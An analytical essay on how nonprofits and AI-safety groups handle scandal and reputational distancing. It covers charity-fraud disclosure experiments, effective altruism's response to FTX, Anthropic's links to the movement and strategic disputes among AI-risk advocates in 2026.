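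Only 1–2% of American adults really know of effective altruism (EA), so an AI safety group that publicly denied any link with Sam Bankman-Fried would introduce most of its audience to the idea of a link. Congressional aides are more likely to have heard it already. The group might do best to answer officials directly and leave the subject out of its public campaigns, though this could look evasive if a journalist found out. PauseAI didn't have that choice after the April 2026 attack, because commentators were already calling the suspect one of its activists. It replied with details of his 34 messages.

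### Whether admitting fraud protects donations

Disclosure is supposed to help because a charity that reports its own fraud looks more honest than one a newspaper exposes. Willems and Faulk tested this in three online experiments with American adults (*Does voluntary disclosure matter when nonprofit organizations violate stakeholder trust?*). Participants imagined they had given $100 to EarthLove, an invented charity, the year before, and said how much they would give this year.

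Some participants read only a description of the charity. Others also read about a fraud, and were either told nothing about how it came out or told that the charity, a newspaper or both had revealed it. In the first experiment, with 298 participants, the fraud was severe and involved three board members. In the second, with 214, it was milder and involved one employee who used the charity's resources for personal benefit. The third repeated both cases with 2,371 participants.

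| What participants read | Experiment 1, severe fraud | Experiment 2, milder fraud | Experiment 3, severe fraud | Experiment 3, milder fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fraud | $94 | $107 | $102 | $102 |
| Fraud, with no word on how it came out | $58 | $80 | $59 | $74 |
| The charity revealed it | $76 | $100 | $64 | $78 |
| A newspaper revealed it | $59 | $67 | $55 | $76 |
| Both revealed it | $76 | $55 | $55 | $73 |

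Fraud reduced intended donations in all three experiments. Disclosure seemed to recover about half of the loss in the first experiment and almost three-quarters in the second, but individual answers varied so much that both gains could be due to chance. In the much larger third experiment, disclosure recovered only about an eighth of the loss from the severe fraud and a seventh of the loss from the milder one, and these gains could also be due to chance.

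The third experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. Willems and Faulk made it large enough to detect a recovery of at least 25% of the loss from severe fraud, or 40% of the loss from milder fraud. In the severe case, people gave more when the charity had disclosed the fraud itself than when a newspaper had exposed it ($64 versus $55), but Willems and Faulk put little weight on this because donations did not differ significantly overall across the four fraud versions. Trust in the charity did differ significantly across those versions, so they suggest that disclosure might begin to repair trust before it affects donations.

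Using nonprofits' tax returns, Harris, Petrovits and Yetman had earlier found that organisations lost less money if they voluntarily disclosed a fraud. Willems and Faulk object that many donors may never have heard of the fraud or the disclosure. Well-run charities may also be more likely to disclose, and might have lost less money anyway. But the tax returns record real income, while participants in the experiments were asked to imagine a past gift to a fictional charity.

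Participants learned who had revealed the fraud but not what the charity did to prevent another one, so the experiments tested confession without any mention of reform. The charity's own people had also committed the fraud, which was not true of an AI safety group that had accepted a grant from FTX in good faith.

### Charities that survived a scandal

It is hard to say what separates charities that recover from those that don't, because the well-known examples are survivors. An article in The Conversation, published during the Oxfam scandal, gives two. Amnesty International removed its founder, Peter Benenson, from a senior post in 1967 after allegations that British intelligence agents had infiltrated the organisation. In the late 2000s it drew criticism for large payoffs to senior staff. Greenpeace has faced accusations of financial mismanagement and criticism of leaders who commuted by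 plane. Both groups kept their public support, which the article attributes to the strong ideals that hold them together.

The article doesn't compare the survivors with charities that collapsed, which may have had equally strong ideals. Amnesty and Greenpeace are also large and famous, so they could lose many supporters and still survive. A better comparison would include every charity that had a scandal of a certain size in a given year, and check whether those that replaced their leaders or published an investigation had recovered more of their income five years later. Even then, charities with better prospects might find it easier to reform.

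The Humane Society's experience suggests that a charity can make a scandal worse by ending an investigation early, since seven directors resigned after its board did this.

### How effective altruism organisations responded to FTX

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, William MacAskill condemned the fraud within days, but on legal advice he said little about his own dealings with Bankman-Fried for more than a year. Such silence can protect an organisation in court, where creditors might use a careless statement against it. But members who want to know what their leaders missed may see the silence as evasion.

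Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. The charity said Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud, but it did not publish the full report. Outsiders therefore had to trust the organisation under suspicion to describe the findings accurately. Critics more often complained that leaders had ignored signs that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, and the finding does not settle that.

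In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced that it had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its charitable arm in 2022. It also planned to turn its projects into independent organisations, so that one project's legal troubles would be less likely to endanger the others. Repayment answers the charge that a charity is living on stolen money. But because the estate had legal claims against recipients, the payment is weaker evidence of good character than a voluntary gift to the victims would have been.

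The surveys don't show whether members approved of these measures. In December 2022, more members praised the community's response than criticised it, but the investigation hadn't finished and the charity hadn't repaid anything. The follow-up survey found slightly lower trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism, but it began around the time of the settlement, and many respondents may not have heard about it.

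In late 2026 the Centre's head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that the movement was "on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at a New York conference that October (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). A busy conference is modest evidence of recovery, since people who left over FTX wouldn't be there, and interest in AI could have brought in newcomers whatever they thought of the response to the scandal.

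### New names and dropped labels

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It presented the new name as part of a plan to work with more donors besides Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and to multiply the good their money does, as a coefficient multiplies a number. Its announcement (cited in Olvera's *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, 2026) also highlighted causes far from AI, such as its early funding of campaigns to build more housing.

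There is no good evidence that a scandal prompted Coefficient Giving's name change, which came three years after FTX collapsed and ten months before officials attacked EA by name. A funder looking for new partners might welcome distance from an old controversy, but it would have reason to choose a new name even without the controversy. If distance was one of the aims, the change achieved little, since Jacobin and the *New York Post* both connected Coefficient Giving with EA in 2026.

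Individuals have dropped the EA label too. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) blames this on scandals, especially Bankman-Fried's, and the follow-up survey gives some support, since nearly a third of respondents had stopped using the name. But people who work on AI have another motive, which is to build political alliances too large for a niche philosophy. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay by a member of the movement, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety, and argues that this is dangerous if people take it too far.

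In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill also wants to keep the movement alive without limiting it to its original concerns, such as global poverty. He observes that AI safety has become a field with its own institutions, and that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups on university campuses. Some of the separation between EA and AI safety would therefore have happened without any scandal.

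### Anthropic and effective altruism

In 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the term. Her brother Dario also keeps his distance from the movement now, eNCA reports, although many people consider him a key figure in its early days. The article's photo caption goes further, saying he "denies any link". Readers can easily confuse declining a label with denying a link, but only the denial conflicts with the record.

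Anthropic's ties to EA are easy to document. Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. This doesn't show that the company follows EA's priorities, but it makes a statement such as "I don't identify with that" sound incomplete to anyone who knows the history.

Critics with very different politics have used that gap. A Trump adviser listed the family's connections in the memo that Curi and Caputo obtained. The philosopher Émile Torres, who considers EA a dangerous cult, wrote in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that "Anthropic is basically an EA organization." Barrabi (2026) contrasted the claim that METR is an independent evaluator with its roots in EA in the *New York Post* article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists*. People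 who share a movement with Anthropic's founders might well go easier on the company, so it is fair to question METR's independence. The article also mentions Bankman-Fried's investment, which has no bearing on that question.

Other critics make the label almost impossible to escape. After Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, Shultz (2026) wrote in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that many of its newly rich staff were effective altruists, "hiding in plain sight" or at least "EA-curious". An employee who rejects the label could still be seen as an effective altruist who is hiding it.

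Anthropic's leaders could instead list their past ties to the movement and explain where they agree and disagree with it. That would leave less for critics to uncover, but it would also give opponents a statement to quote in later attacks, and it might not satisfy people who object to the ties themselves. No one has tested which approach loses more trust.

### Silence during the attacks of 2026

Olvera, a former diplomat, complained in October 2026 that much of the EA movement "isn't speaking up". One reason is that nobody is in charge. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP this was a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". A movement without a spokesperson can't easily correct a false claim, but it also has no single person whose disgrace would discredit everyone, as Bankman-Fried's nearly did.

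Robinson favours speaking up, because people are now curious about EA. He and Olvera both stress the movement's work outside AI. Olvera cites an estimate that its donations have saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries. Robinson said that "EA is AI safety" would be a false statement, and that global health had received much more money than AI for many years.

Critics can challenge that second claim. According to Jacobin's figures, Coefficient Giving spent more than three times as much on long-term and existential risks in 2025 as on global health. Robinson may still be right about the movement's total spending over many years, which includes other donors, but a critic could make him look misleading by citing only the latest figures from the best-known funder.

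This defence can also hurt AI risk advocates. Olvera writes in her subtitle that many members, "even in AI safety", don't share the view that AI will kill everyone, and in her title that EA's "loudest minority" is shaping its reputation. She may be right, but a sceptical official could take this to mean that even the movement that funded the warnings doesn't believe them.

### Insiders, protesters and new leaders

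AI risk advocates disagree about whom to ally with. Some want to keep research and policy work apart from activism. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, wrote that a popular movement would expose reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters", according to Transformer. He also expects such a movement to demand unworkable policies. Insiders can cite results, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and safety requirements in the EU's AI Act.

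Some of those results did not last. Trump rescinded the executive order, and insiders had no large group of voters to defend it. Working inside AI companies also discourages candour, because a researcher who needs access to a company's models has a reason to criticise it gently. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, thinks some safety advocates are wrong to treat certain AI companies as "good guys".

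Others want a broad movement that uses many tactics. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab argues that climate groups benefit from their variety because they agree on one goal, limiting global warming. She isn't sure people worried about AI could find a similar goal. Hollywood writers, opponents of data centres and researchers who fear extinction want different things. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that passionate people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm such an alliance, citing arguments over data centres' water use as an example.

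A larger movement has less control over who acts in its name. PauseAI US welcomes people with any concern about AI, but tries to limit this problem by requiring them to accept its proposed solutions. Still, the group can't vet everyone who repeats its slogans, and a movement with more members will probably have more scandals.

Groups can be open about extinction without organizing mass protests. The campaign group ControlAI buys advertisements for the public and sends unsolicited emails to politicians. Alfour (2026), who works for ControlAI, reports in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. Alfour uses these figures to argue that colleagues who advised the group to talk about "current issues" were wrong. The figures show that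 many politicians will put their names to a warning about extinction. But lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more sympathetic than the rest, and supporting a campaign is much less risky for them than voting against their party.

Another group wants people outside EA to lead. Williams, who thinks EA has grown too close to AI companies, called in November 2026 for "humanists to take the lead". Two months earlier, Dan Hendrycks warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Hendrycks is himself a prominent advocate for AI safety who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

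Their best argument concerns conflicts of interest, and it doesn't depend on any scandal. Torres expects Anthropic's sale of shares to bring billions of dollars to EA causes. A charity that relies on gifts of Anthropic shares would lose money if governments stopped Anthropic from building more powerful models. Even if its staff sincerely wanted governments to do this, outsiders would have reason to doubt them.

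But new leaders would have to find other money, and few donors could replace Coefficient Giving. If the new leaders accepted EA money, opponents could trace it. Humans First, a campaign for AI safeguards aimed at conservatives, recruited a correspondent from Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme as a co-founder, and Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed its founding document. Dossier still called the campaign a "censorship vehicle" built by the "Effective Altruist (EA) left".

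### How distancing divides allies

Distancing works best when a group tells people something true that they didn't know, such as that PauseAI and Stop AI are separate organisations. When the group does have ties to those involved in the scandal, people can check its statement against grant records, old interviews and family relationships. If they find that the group understated those ties, they have reason to doubt its honesty as well as its choice of associates.

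A public break also makes remaining allies feel that associating with them is embarrassing. According to James Baldwin, Martin Luther King lost standing with some young supporters when he accepted Bayard Rustin's resignation in 1960. In 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism publicly objected to Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison. The Centre had good reason to state its disagreement, but Manifund's supporters could see the objection as an attack on a small organisation already in legal trouble.

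One group's departure can also give the others more reason to leave. Suppose, with invented scores, that five groups share a label and that people who know them well would rate them 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 out of 10. Strangers know only the label, so they assume every group is average, a 6. The group rated 8 loses two points by using the label, so it leaves. The average of the other four is 5.5, so the group rated 7 now loses 1.5 points instead of 1, and the group rated 6, which had lost nothing, loses half a point. If the group rated 7 leaves too, the average falls to 5, and the group rated 6 loses a full point.

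Dropping the label is sensible for each group, but it leaves the label to the groups with the weakest reputations. This hurts people who keep it out of loyalty or because they believe in the ideas. Groups can avoid some of this harm by objecting to conduct instead of a label. For example, PauseAI's ban on illegal protest separates it from Stop AI's methods without requiring anyone to renounce a philosophy or a friend.
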